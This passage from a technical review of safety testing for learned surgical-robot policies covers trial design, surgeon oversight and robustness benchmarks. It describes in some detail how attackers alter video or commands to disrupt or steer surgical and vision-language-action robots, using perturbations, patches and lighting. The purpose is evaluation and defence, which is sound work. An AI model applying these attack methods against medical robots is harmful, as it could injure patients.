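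Judging by the final image can also miss harm done along the way, since a robot could pinch the bowel hard and still finish in a perfect position. A success rate also doesn't show how serious the failures were. In two of the three failures on pig bowel, the robot grasped two loops at once but completed the pull. The third was a complete failure. Chen and colleagues sensibly stopped any trial in which the robot seemed likely to damage tissue, but they recorded these trials and timeouts alike as failures, so the failure count doesn't show how many trials put tissue at risk. Yee and colleagues did better by counting their serious failures separately. A regulatory file should go further and sort failures by the injury they would cause in a patient.

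Human interventions are the last and hardest thing to count. If a surgeon grabs the controls because the needle looks too deep, nobody learns whether the policy would have corrected itself. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats such episodes as unresolved. Suppose that in 100 stitches the policy causes 2 injuries and the surgeon intervenes in 6 others. Without the interventions, the policy would have caused between 2 and 8 injuries. This range is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 100 stitches. Counting all 6 interventions as failures would be pessimistic, because operators often step in before they need to, as *Mulligan* points out, but excluding them would be worse.

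### What past clearances rested on

By these standards, the evidence behind surgical robots already on the market looks thin. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened almost 38,000 database records and identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared or authorised between 2015 and 2023. The FDA cleared 44 of them through the 510(k) route and authorised 5 through De Novo. Only 19 (39%) had accompanying clinical data.

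The share of robots accompanied by clinical data rises with autonomy, from 13 of 42 at Level 1 to 3 of 4 at Level 2 and all 3 at Level 3. A gap this large between Level 1 and the higher levels would rarely arise by chance, but the kind of procedure may explain part of it. One researcher did the screening, largely from public summaries. These can leave out data that the FDA saw, so the overall share of 39% may be an undercount.

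The robots without clinical data offer little reassurance to the manufacturer of a learned policy. Most of them repeat a surgeon's movements, so a bench test of accuracy covers a large part of what the machine contributes. The Level 3 robots on Lee and colleagues' list mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes such systems as able to suture or manipulate tissue, which doesn't match that list. FDA documents mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements, so none of the 49 is a precedent for a network that chooses where to put a needle.

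### Does a supervising surgeon justify a smaller trial?

Lee and colleagues observe that current Level 2 and 3 robots manage risk by having the surgeon review and decide what the machine should do. A company could use this oversight to justify running fewer tests. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that injuries occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 stitches takes 2,995 stitches without an injury. The company could instead test two probabilities from its risk analysis separately, aiming to show that dangerous motions occur in fewer than 1 in 100 stitches ($P_1$) and that the surgeon misses fewer than 1 in 10 of them ($P_2$). Establishing both bounds together at the same confidence takes 368 stitches without a dangerous motion and 36 dangerous motions that the surgeon stops every time, or about 400 tests instead of 3,000.

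The arithmetic is correct, but the 36 dangerous motions have to resemble the errors the policy will really make. A better policy makes fewer errors, so less is known about the ones that remain. If this policy made none in 368 stitches, the company has no real ones to use and has to invent them. Engineers will probably invent errors they can imagine, such as a needle that veers visibly to one side, and surgeons will catch those. A surgeon would miss an error like a needle that goes 2 mm too deep while looking normal.

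Surgeons who know their vigilance is being tested will be more vigilant than usual. How quickly they can react needs to be measured separately.

A human is not a perfectly safe fallback either. In Yee and colleagues' rabbit operations, the instrument sometimes moved more than 5 mm from its entry point, the limit at which the robot was meant to abort. Every recorded instance happened while a person was controlling the arms. Four animals are too few to prove much, and people may have controlled the arms in the more difficult moments, but a file that assumes the risk ends when the surgeon takes over omits a hazard.

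Lee and colleagues doubt that holding the surgeon responsible will be enough for more autonomous robots, and their doubt seems justified when it comes to trial size. Supervision is a good reason to allow a first study in ten patients, because it limits the harm to those patients. It can also reduce the number of trials needed to support a safety claim, but only if the company has measured how often surgeons miss realistic errors. Without that measurement, the company would have to test the surgeon and robot together and count the injuries, which would again require 2,995 stitches, or more if they come from only a few patients.

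## What attack experiments on robot policies have found

Performance trials assume that the policy receives the image the camera took. Someone who can alter that image in transit may be able to make a competent policy fail. Researchers have tested this mostly on simulated or laboratory robots that handle blocks, cans and household objects. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and KTH in Stockholm published what they describe as the first such study of policies that control surgical instruments.

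### Altered commands and altered images

Surgical robots could be attacked long before they had learned policies. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line. Such lines cost too much for wide use, and Jin and colleagues describe how remote surgery has since moved to commercial 5G and fibre networks, where an attacker has a better chance of reaching the traffic.

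In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) tested attacks on a Raven II, a research robot for surgery, at the University of Washington. They connected an attacking computer to the network between the robot and its console. Twenty engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs.

One classification groups attacks by what happens to the surgeon's intention. An attacker may change or delay the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. An attacker may instead change the feedback to the surgeon, such as the video, so that the surgeon unknowingly makes a harmful movement. In a hijacking, the robot ignores the surgeon and does something else.

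Attacks on the commands worked well. The robot stayed usable, with difficulty, when the attacker discarded a little over half of the command packets, and was almost unusable at 90%. Three participants took 33 to 65 seconds to complete the task without interference, and 229 to 745 seconds when the attacker delayed each command by a random 300 to 700 milliseconds. The team could also override the surgeon completely, or interrupt the operation by triggering the emergency stop with a single packet.

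Bonaci and colleagues expected attacks on the video to be harder to carry out, because the robot sends so much data, but also harder to notice. Popular Science's *Robots Used In Long-Distance Surgery Can Easily Be Hacked* reported that the researchers found the video link was publicly accessible.

In those experiments, a false image could do harm only by deceiving a person. A learned policy turns the image directly into motion, so anyone who controls the image has some control over the instrument without sending any commands. Verifying the sender of each command wouldn't catch this, because the commands do come from the genuine policy. Medical Design Briefs described another defence that the Washington engineers were developing, which recognises a surgeon by the forces she applies at the console. It would have no forces to measure while a policy is in control. Encrypting the link, which the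 team also recommended, could protect the video as well as the commands.

### How researchers describe an attack

Researchers describe an attack partly by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights. A grey-box attacker knows the type of policy and its architecture but not the weights, so they prepare the attack on a similar policy. A black-box attacker knows none of this and must rely on an attack prepared on one policy working on a different one.

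The intended effect matters too. In a disruptive attack, the attacker wants the robot's action $a'_t$ to be as far as possible, in whatever direction, from the action $a_t$ that the true image would have produced. In a steering attack, the attacker wants a particular change $b$, so that

$$a'_t \approx a_t + b$$

In suturing, $b$ might lift the needle too far or push it too deep. Steering is harder because the attacker has to control the error's direction as well as its size.

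An attacker can change the image in several ways. A fixed perturbation is a pattern that the attacker computes beforehand and adds to every image. It takes almost no time to apply, but it can't adapt to the scene. A per-image perturbation is a new pattern that the attacker computes for each image while the robot is moving. Both must stay within a perturbation budget, a limit on the size of the change that keeps it hard to see. A photometric perturbation resembles a natural change in brightness or contrast. It also varies from image to image, but it has no fixed budget, so it may be larger as long as it looks like a plausible change in lighting.

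### The Berkeley and KTH trials

Jin and colleagues used all of these perturbations for both purposes, always as white-box attacks. They assumed an attacker who could alter the video but not the joint readings or the commands. They attacked an ACT policy, a Diffusion Policy and π0, each of which they had trained for two tasks on phantoms.

The first task was debridement, the removal of dead or infected tissue from a wound. The robot had to pick up a foam cube from a soft, flesh-like surface and drop it in a container. In the suturing task, the robot had to insert a needle into artificial tissue with a raised wound. An experienced operator had demonstrated debridement 80 times and suturing 100 times.

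The team ran ten trials for each combination of policy, task and type of image. That makes 480 trials for the main comparison, and tests of transfer and defences bring the total to 620. In debridement, the policies succeeded this many times out of ten:

| Images | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Fixed perturbation, disruptive | 6 | 5 | 0 |
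| Per-image perturbation, disruptive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Photometric perturbation, disruptive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed perturbation, steering | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Per-image perturbation, steering | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Photometric perturbation, steering | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As a control, the three policies were also tested with random noise about as hard to see as the fixed and per-image perturbations. Together they still succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 25 of 30 on clean images. The attacks therefore worked because their patterns were deliberately chosen, not because they slightly damaged the image.

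Averaged over all the attacks, success in debridement fell from 83% to 17%. Success in suturing fell from roughly 60% to under 10%. Small errors in direction are enough to ruin a stitch. In failed attempts, the needle struck the bottom of the phantom, went through only one side of the wound, or snapped.

Jin and colleagues summarise these results as an average reduction of 61% in success rates, measured in percentage points. The average success rate across both tasks fell from about 73% to about 12%, a relative reduction of about 84%. The paper's text also gives average drops under disruptive attacks of 63 points for ACT and 67 points for each of the other two policies, but the tables give about 57 for one of those two. This mistake doesn't affect the main finding.

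### What ten trials can establish

With ten trials per condition, some of these results are much firmer than others. For ACT in debridement, successes fell from 9 of 10 to 6 of 10 under the fixed disruptive perturbation. If the perturbation made no difference, the 15 successes would still split at least this unevenly between the two groups about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.30$), so this result alone is weak evidence that the perturbation had any effect.

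By contrast, chance alone would produce a fall from 9 of 10 to 0 of 10 only about once in 8,000 experiments ($p \approx 0.0001$). The per-image and photometric attacks reduced nearly every policy to zero, so they almost certainly work in this set-up.

The fixed perturbation probably has a real effect too. ACT and Diffusion Policy together succeeded in 18 of 20 clean trials but only 11 of 20 under the disruptive version ($p \approx 0.03$). π0's successes fell from 7 to 0, which is significant even without pooling. There are too few trials to rank the policies, though, so a manufacturer shouldn't choose ACT over Diffusion Policy because it succeeded 6 times rather than 5 under the disruptive version.

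The table counts a trial as a failure whether the gripper stops short of the foam or drives into the phantom, so it doesn't show how many of the attacked trials would have put a patient at risk.

### Did the steering attacks steer?

Jin and colleagues measured the strength of a steering attack by how far it shifted one wrist joint in the chosen direction, as a percentage of that joint's normal movement. In debridement, the photometric attack shifted the joint by 1.9% to 4.6%, depending on the policy. The fixed perturbation shifted it by less than 1%. The effect of the per-image perturbation ranged from 0.8% in the chosen direction to 1.1% in the opposite direction.

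In practice, the per-image attack disrupted the robot without steering it anywhere in particular, reducing success to between 0 and 2 out of 10. Only the photometric attack steered it much, and the steering was slight at any single step.

The team argues that small shifts build up in closed loop and move the instrument in the direction the attacker wants. This is plausible, but a constant 5% bias would add up to only about 5% of the distance the joint travels. Much of the failure may come from the policy's own reaction to instrument positions that were rare in the demonstrations, or from changes in the other joints. The cause hardly matters to the patient, but it affects how much control we should credit to the attacker. These results are better evidence that an attacker could spoil a stitch than that an attacker could aim the needle at a chosen vessel.

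The attacks also differed greatly in speed. Computing one per-image perturbation took about 85 milliseconds for ACT, 3 seconds for π0 and 5 seconds for Diffusion Policy. Even a simple check on video delay should detect an attacker who held up the video for 5 seconds per image. For π0 and Diffusion Policy, the per-image results therefore describe a worst case more than a practical threat. The photometric attack took 4 to 14 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough to use on a moving robot.

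### Would anyone notice?

The structural similarity index measures how closely an altered image matches the original, with 1 meaning identical. In debridement, the fixed and per-image perturbations scored 0.94 to 0.97, about the same as random noise. The photometric perturbations changed the image considerably more, scoring 0.83 to 0.90 when used for steering and 0.68 to 0.81 when used for disruption. However, they stayed fairly steady from one frame to the next, and a surgeon may attribute a steady shift in brightness to the lamp.

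The team also tested human observers, because an index doesn't measure what a person would notice. Nine students completed 27 viewings in total. On average, they took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds to notice that something was wrong, depending on the condition, and the corresponding instrument deviations ranged from 11.7 to 43.4 mm.

The sample was small and made up of students, and an experienced surgeon might recognise a bad motion sooner. But the students had come to watch for problems, and a surgeon who notices one still has to take hold of the controls. These averages aren't a reliable estimate of a surgeon's reaction time, but they are a reason not to assume that a supervisor will stop the instrument within a few millimetres.

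### Transfer, defences and the laboratory setting

To test how much protection a manufacturer would get from keeping its policy's weights secret, Jin and colleagues prepared attacks on ACT and used them against π0 in suturing. The fixed perturbation transferred poorly. The photometric one still disrupted π0, even though the two policies have very different architectures. Attacks prepared from the debridement data had only a limited effect on suturing.

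Secrecy therefore gives only partial protection. The attacker still needed a policy for the same task, and that policy had learned from the same demonstrations as the target. An outsider would have to collect similar data or find published data. Jin and colleagues point out that releasing surgical datasets and policy weights makes this easier. Research groups have good reasons to share their data, but a company that adapts a public model should assume that an attacker can study it too.

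The defences gave mixed results. Compressing the image before passing it to the policy helped against some attacks. Compression discards fine detail that a viewer would hardly miss, including part of a small perturbation. It would probably help less against a change in overall brightness, which survives compression.

The team also tried adversarial training, in which the policy is trained on attacked images. This reduced success on clean images from 9 of 10 to 3 of 10, which is unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.02$). A hospital would be unlikely to accept a robot that fails most of its ordinary tasks in order to resist an attack that may never happen. There were too few demonstrations for this to be a fair test of the method in general, and a larger dataset might give a better result.

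The laboratory also differed from an operating room in that the policies received images from a camera mounted outside the phantom rather than from an endoscope. An endoscope carries its own light and works close to wet tissue, so its images are full of glare and shadow. These trials can't show whether training on such images would make a policy less sensitive to a photometric attack, or whether an attack would be easier to hide in them.

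The study is also recent, and no other group seems to have repeated its experiments on a surgical robot. An earlier version, *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, covered 560 trials and reported the same 61%. Its project page listed it as under review.

### Fixed perturbations in simulation

Other robot policies fail in much the same way. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* showed in 2017 that small changes to the input could badly degrade policies trained by reinforcement learning. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of policies trained by imitation. They attacked five algorithms, including Diffusion Policy, with fixed perturbations. They used a simulated robot, so they could run each policy 150 times per condition instead of ten.

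The tasks were lifting a cube, moving a drink can to a bin and fitting a square nut over a rod. White-box attacks cut Diffusion Policy's success rate from 100% to 47% on the cube, from 97% to 0% on the can and from 96% to 1% on the nut. Fitting a nut fails with errors that don't matter when lifting a cube. This agrees with the difference between debridement and suturing, and suggests that a manufacturer can't use an attack test on an easy task as evidence of robustness on a harder one.

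One algorithm, implicit behaviour cloning, seemed to resist the attacks. On the cube task, its success rate fell only from 76% to 69%. On the can task, it fell from 2% to 1%, but this result can't be used to judge robustness because the policy could hardly do the task even without an attack. Robustness figures can be very misleading when reported without the success rate before the attack.

Kalra and colleagues report that white-box attacks reduced average success by at least 65% on every task. This is a relative reduction, so it should be compared with the surgical study's 84% figure rather than its 61%. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the surgical average includes stronger attacks than fixed perturbations. In debridement, the fixed disruptive perturbation still left Diffusion Policy with 5 successes in 10, far better than its results on the can or nut tasks. Noise from real cameras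 may make a fixed pattern less effective, but the tasks and perturbation budgets also differ.

The black-box results are more worrying for anyone relying on keeping a policy secret. A perturbation prepared on Diffusion Policy reduced the simplest imitation policy's success rate from 72% under random noise to 1% on the can task, and from 64% to 4% on the nut task. The success rate of a transformer-based policy fell from 93% to 50% and from 68% to 22% on the same two tasks. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Diffusion Policy still succeeded 93% of the time on the nut task under a perturbation prepared on the simplest policy.

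This transfer may be harder in practice than these results suggest, because all five algorithms used the same type of image-processing network and all the policies had trained for the same benchmark tasks. Kalra and colleagues also report that black-box transfer reduced success on the cube by up to 88%, from 95% to 11%. Random noise alone reduced the same policy's success to 41%, which accounts for more than half of that drop.

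### Patches, objects and lighting

Attack research on vision-language-action models has concentrated on things an attacker could place in front of the robot. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a 2025 conference paper, made the same distinction between disrupting the robot's actions and directing them. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed a patch (a patterned area within the camera's view) that requires no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or of the robot. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports black-box transfer in closed-loop tests on five policies. In this attack, the position of the patch determines which object the robot will mishandle, so the attacker can choose the object.

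These attacks also work on real robots. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a patterned sphere in view of π0 and another model, both in simulation and with real robots. The models' average success rates fell by 31% to 40%, and came close to zero in complicated scenes. The objects in *Beyond the Patch* (2026) came from a simulator but still misled a real robot in dim, bright and changing light, and were only slightly less effective.

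A patterned sphere inside the abdomen is not a realistic threat because the surgeon would see it, so Jin and colleagues concentrated on subtle changes. But sponges, needles and instruments with printed markings do enter the view, so a manufacturer can't dismiss physical patterns entirely. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that even random, unoptimised patches raised the failure rates of the models it tested. This raises a more ordinary concern, since a drop of blood on the lens also covers part of the image.

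Models that take written instructions can also be attacked through those instructions. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) combines changes to the wording with changes to the image, so that the two no longer match. In SRT-H, the gallbladder system, one policy instructs the other in words, so a false image might cause a wrong instruction as well as a wrong motion.

Lighting attacks are the closest to the surgical case. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a simulated spotlight with carefully chosen settings reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a public vision-language-action model, from 84% to 1.6% on one set of tasks. A lamp could produce such an image without anyone tampering with the video, so the failure might also occur by accident.

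*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) compared how random and optimised lighting changes affect the same policies in simulated robots that navigate indoors. Random changes in brightness caused failures in 12% to 75% of cases, depending on the task and the model. Changes optimised to cause failures did so in 47% to 100%.

The surgical study has no such control for its photometric attack. Its random noise was much fainter than the photometric changes, so the comparison can't show whether an unplanned lighting change of the same size would also have stopped the robot. If it would, the attack has exposed a weakness that could injure patients even without an attacker, and the manufacturer should fix that before securing the video link.

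## Designing a robustness test for a surgical policy

A manufacturer could run the control experiment for lighting that the surgical attack study lacked. It would still have to decide which other disturbances to test, how strong to make them and what to measure, because no standard test for surgical policies specifies these choices. Machine-learning researchers have a standard test for image classifiers, which are networks that identify what a picture shows. That test is a useful starting point because its rules were developed over years in which defences looked strong and then failed.

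### How researchers test image classifiers

RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by how well they withstand adversarial perturbations. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change an attacker makes:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j+\delta)=y_j \ \text{ for every } \ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\right]$$

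Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_j$ an image and $y_j$ its correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, the attacker's usual budget is a change of up to 8 steps in every colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories, the budget is 4/255.

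Nobody can try every permitted change, so RobustBench uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two follow the classifier's gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to increase the error. Another searches for the smallest change that changes the predicted label, and the last uses only the classifier's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the previous ones. The share still labeled correctly after all four is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have fooled the classifier on more images.

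AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a researcher can't weaken it by choosing poor ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found that the original papers had overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists recent results. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% when an attacker may change each colour value by 3%. On ImageNet, the most robust model labels 78.80% of unaltered images correctly and 62.12% under attack. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen about nine points since 2021, when the leading model reached about 66.6%, but the newest model on the list dates from 2024.

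Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or similar design, and the defended models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the dataset and budget. He complains that papers rarely report this comparison. A surgical robot manufacturer should report it for any defence in its product.

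*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at a budget of 8/255 are so large that even simple software detects nearly all of them. Researchers chose these budgets to keep the correct label the same, not because a real attacker would be held to them. A manufacturer that copied 8/255 into a surgical test could not justify that number to a reviewer.

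### Where classifier tests and robot trials differ

| | Classifier benchmark | Robot trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tested | One image | One attempt at a task |
| Disturbances | The worst change the attacks find within a fixed budget | A few changes chosen by the team, or none |
| Metric | Share of images labelled correctly | Share of attempts completed |
| Closed loop | No | Yes |
| Number of trials | Thousands of images | Often 5 to 20 attempts per condition |
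| Human supervisor | None | Often present, with varying rules on stepping in |
| Link to harm | None | Indirect, since a failed attempt may or may not injure |

A reviewer can't convert a per-image score into a failure rate per stitch. Suppose a policy processes ten images a second and takes 30 seconds, or 300 images, to complete a stitch. If it scores 99.9% under attack, meaning the attack misleads it on 1 image in 1,000, and the errors are independent, about 26% of stitches will contain at least one error. But a wrong motion may do no damage if the policy corrects it from the next image. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the errors make a stitch fail.

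The metric for classifiers, which counts each label as right or wrong, doesn't transfer either, because the error in a motion is a distance. Before counting failures, the test team has to specify how much error the tissue can tolerate.

In most robot trials, the team picks a few disturbances by judgement. If the robot passes with the lamp turned down by half, the reviewer doesn't know whether it would have failed with the lamp turned down by a third and tilted. AutoAttack addresses this by searching for the worst case, but only among small changes to pixel values, which don't include smoke. RobustBench ranks models separately on blur and similar natural changes, but it averages the results instead of looking for the worst. A robot team can't run a worst-case search on a physical robot, because testing each disturbance would take several attempts on a phantom.

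A supervising surgeon affects what counts as a failure. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* scored its thread-holding robot in two ways. In the controlled trials, the gripper had to touch the thread with millimetre precision, and no surgeon could help. In rounds of five stitches with a surgeon, the surgeon could nudge the thread by a few millimetres, and a round failed only if the surgeon had to stop and correct the robot. Both rules are reasonable, but the second measures the surgeon and the robot together, so a reviewer who sees only a success rate can't tell how much the surgeon contributed.

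Neither practice measures injury, so a surgical test has to score it separately.

### Robustness benchmarks for robot policies

Since 2025, robotics researchers have begun to test policies in closed loop under large sets of planned disturbances. The main benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested ten models on simulated household tasks on which many models score above 90%. It changed one factor at a time: the camera position, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects.

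Two papers from October 2026 give newer results. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model called ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) tested its own model of that name. The table compares them with two of the 2025 models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, by success rate:

| Disturbance | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Camera position | 16% | 60% | 66% | 61% |
| Robot's starting position | 7% | 37% | 61% | 96% |
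| Lighting | 80% | 86% | 95% | 87% |

The newest model has almost solved the problem of unfamiliar starting positions, where π0 failed. Camera position remains difficult, and the best competing model that *ΔWAM* lists still fails about a quarter of the time when the camera moves.

Wrist cameras explain part of the difference between models. When a camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of attempts, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 17%. The wrist camera also helped when the lighting changed. Some surgical research robots carry wrist cameras that may never be used in patients because, as Lin and colleagues point out, they require a wider opening in the body and blood can easily cover them. A manufacturer that removes the wrist cameras for clinical use can't rely on robustness results obtained with them.

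LIBERO-Plus makes up much of the shortfall in the number of tests. ABot-M0 succeeded on 80% of 10,030 variants, but it ran only once on each, so the result doesn't show which variants it would fail every time. The difficulty levels are also a poor guide to real-world conditions. *See What Matters* (2026) explains that the benchmark grades each task from 1 to 5 by how many of four reference models completed it, so a level 5 disturbance is one that older models failed to handle, and it may not be severe or common. The benchmark also doesn't search for the worst change, and it measures only success on household tasks.

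Surgical experiments are much smaller. *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026) compared a new policy with ACT. Both succeeded 95% of the time with the camera in its calibrated position. Shifting the camera by up to 3 cm reduced the new policy's success rate to 65% and ACT's to 35%. Rotating it by up to 10 degrees reduced them to 40% and 15%. Surgeons move the endoscope constantly, and the operating limits in the bowel example allow it to be anywhere from 6 to 10 cm from the cut. A policy that performed like these two might often fail within those limits.

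Lin and colleagues tested their grasping policy on a phantom while tilting the camera, changing the background, moving the target, and adding noise to the camera position, the commands and the image. The policy succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts without disturbance and 87 of 140 with it. A drop from 75% to 62% would arise by chance more than one time in ten with samples of this size, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the disturbances lowered the success rate. The policy did worst, succeeding in 11 of 20 attempts, when the target moved back and forth, roughly as tissue does during breathing.

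### Benchmarks for surgical images

Other researchers have tested networks on surgical video with smoke, blood or blur, but without a robot. *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing models that identify what is happening in a video, using recordings altered with six effects: defocus, fog, image noise, motion blur, lost data packets and smoke. On gallbladder operations, smoke reduced the three models' accuracy from 39–44% to about 7%.

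The team then adapted one of the models using a small set of clear images. Its accuracy in smoke rose to 39%, against 47% on clear video, and was now lowest under motion blur, at 17%. Developers who fix the most obvious weakness therefore have to repeat the whole set of tests. The gallbladder test set contained only five videos. Because the team tested each effect at a single, high severity, the results can't show how much smoke a model tolerates before it fails, which a manufacturer would need to know to set operating limits.

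The best design for testing real disturbances comes from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*. They recorded a da Vinci robot's motions in front of animal tissue, then replayed them with smoke from a fog machine, with fake blood, and with the camera light turned down. Each disturbed image therefore has an undisturbed counterpart with the instruments in the same place. In ordinary surgical video, smoke appears mainly when a hot instrument touches tissue, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the instrument's position. The physical set-up also captures side effects that digital filters tend to miss. For example, dimming the light makes the image noisier as well as darker.

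Ten teams submitted networks that mark which pixels belong to the instruments and were trained without smoky, bloody or dark images. The winners averaged 0.94 on an overlap score where 1 is perfect. This suggests that surgical networks can learn to cope with foreseeable disturbances. But an instrument's shaft covers far more pixels than its tip, so a network could score 0.94 and still misplace the tip, which touches the patient.

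Two image datasets made for removing smoke could also supply test images. *Benchmarking Endoscopic Surgical Image Restoration and Beyond* (2025) describes 3,113 images obscured by smoke, fog or splashes, from operations on 414 patients, though only 137 show splashes. *Seeing Through Smoke* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues at Intuitive Surgical, 2026) describes 5,817 pairs of smoky and clear images from the da Vinci.

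None of these four image collections treats glare as a separate condition, although a reflection mistaken for a needle is one of the hazards in the suturing example. Their images are realistic but include no motion. LIBERO-Plus includes motion but doesn't cover surgery, so a manufacturer will have to combine the two approaches itself.

### From the hazard table to the phantom

The team takes its list of disturbances from the hazard table. Smoke and reflections affect the policy's camera input, and slack in the mechanism affects its joint readings. For a vision-language-action model, the list should also include wrong instructions. The team then gives each disturbance a measurable range. For smoke, it could use the loss of contrast at the edge of the cut, from none to slightly more than the operating limits allow, because surgeons will sometimes exceed those limits.

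The range for attacks depends on where an attacker could access the video path. An attacker with access to the cable alters the full-size image before the software shrinks it, so the test team should alter the image at the same point and run it through the real software. The team should also compare each adversarial perturbation with a random change of the same kind and size as a control.

The team can screen the disturbances on recorded images before it moves a robot. It runs the policy on each image with and without the disturbance and calculates how far apart the two sets of commands would place the instrument's tip:

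$$d = \max_{k}\ \left\|x_k(i+\delta,\,p) - x_k(i,\,p)\right\|$$

Here $x_k$ is the tip's position after the $k$-th action in the chunk, and $d$ is in millimetres. Testing 20,000 images with 50 disturbances each takes a million comparisons, or about 14 hours at 50 milliseconds per comparison. For attacks, the team searches for the perturbation that makes $d$ as large as possible. With Diffusion Policy, the team should start both runs from the same random numbers, because otherwise it would count the policy's ordinary variation as an effect of the disturbance. Paired recordings like those of Ding and colleagues would let the team include real smoke and fake blood.

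This screening can rank disturbances but can't show that a policy is safe. A large $d$ may be harmless if the needle passes on the other side of an obstacle, and a small one may matter if it recurs in every image. In the rabbit appendix study, designs with lower error on recorded images had more serious failures in closed loop. The team should therefore also send a random sample of low-ranked cases to the next stage. If these fail as often as the high-ranked ones, the screening isn't finding the dangerous disturbances.

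The policy runs in closed loop in simulation, under the worst cases and from many starting positions. The team should vary the start and duration of each disturbance, since an attacker would choose the moment the needle enters the tissue. The team should also combine disturbances, because smoke and a shifted camera may together cause failures that neither causes alone. The simulator must reproduce these effects well enough to meet the credibility requirements for computer models.

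The test must use the same control settings as the product. *How vulnerable is my policy?* (Patil, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) found that Diffusion Policy became significantly easier to attack when it predicted future actions in shorter chunks. Testing a network with long chunks therefore provides little evidence about its robustness with short ones. Manufacturers can't simply choose long chunks, because they slow the robot's reactions.

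Finally, the team repeats the worst cases on phantoms or removed organs. It sets the number of attempts beforehand, using the sample-size formulas for failure rates. It also mixes disturbed and undisturbed attempts in random order so that the operator doesn't know which is which. For the suturing robot, a plan might cover the two worst natural disturbances, the two worst attacks, a random control and clear images, with 30 attempts at each, or 180 stitches in total. If a condition produced no dangerous motions in 30 independent attempts, the team could rule out a rate above about 10%.

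The physical trials give far too coarse an estimate to establish that a failure is rare. They mainly show whether the simulated failures really occur and are about as severe as predicted. If a failure occurs on the phantom but did not appear in simulation, the team has to correct the simulator and search again.

### Scoring the danger as well as the task

The measures that Jin and colleagues used suit a study of whether attacks work. A manufacturer also needs to know what the instrument did to the tissue, so it could record:

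- Tip deviation: how far the needle goes outside the permitted path, in millimetres. Measuring only the distance from the undisturbed path would penalise a different but equally good stitch.
- Force: the highest force on the tissue and how long it stays above the set limit. A sensor under the phantom can measure both.
- Entry into protected tissue: whether the needle reaches the back wall of the bowel, how deep it goes and for how long. A conductive layer in the phantom could register the contact.
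- Warning time: the interval between the first visible error and the first dangerous contact.

Warning time indicates whether supervision could help. A needle moving at 10 mm per second covers 3 mm in 0.3 seconds, while the students in the Berkeley and KTH study took at least 1.8 seconds on average to notice a problem. If many failures in the tests come with so little warning, the manufacturer can't count on the surgeon to prevent them.

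The results should still include task success, because a robot that freezes as soon as it detects smoke would score perfectly on every other measure. But task success should not be the main result. Suppose two policies each complete 18 of 20 stitches in smoke. In its two failures, the first policy stops short of the tissue, while the second pushes the needle 6 mm too deep. Only the first might be fit for a trial in patients, even though both have the same success rate.

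The team should first run these tests without letting anyone correct the robot, except to prevent damage to the equipment. Trials with surgeons can follow as a separate experiment.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

If the product includes a defence, the test has to assume that the attacker knows about it. Croce and colleagues explain that many proposed defences made the usual attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. For this reason, RobustBench's ranking excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each image.

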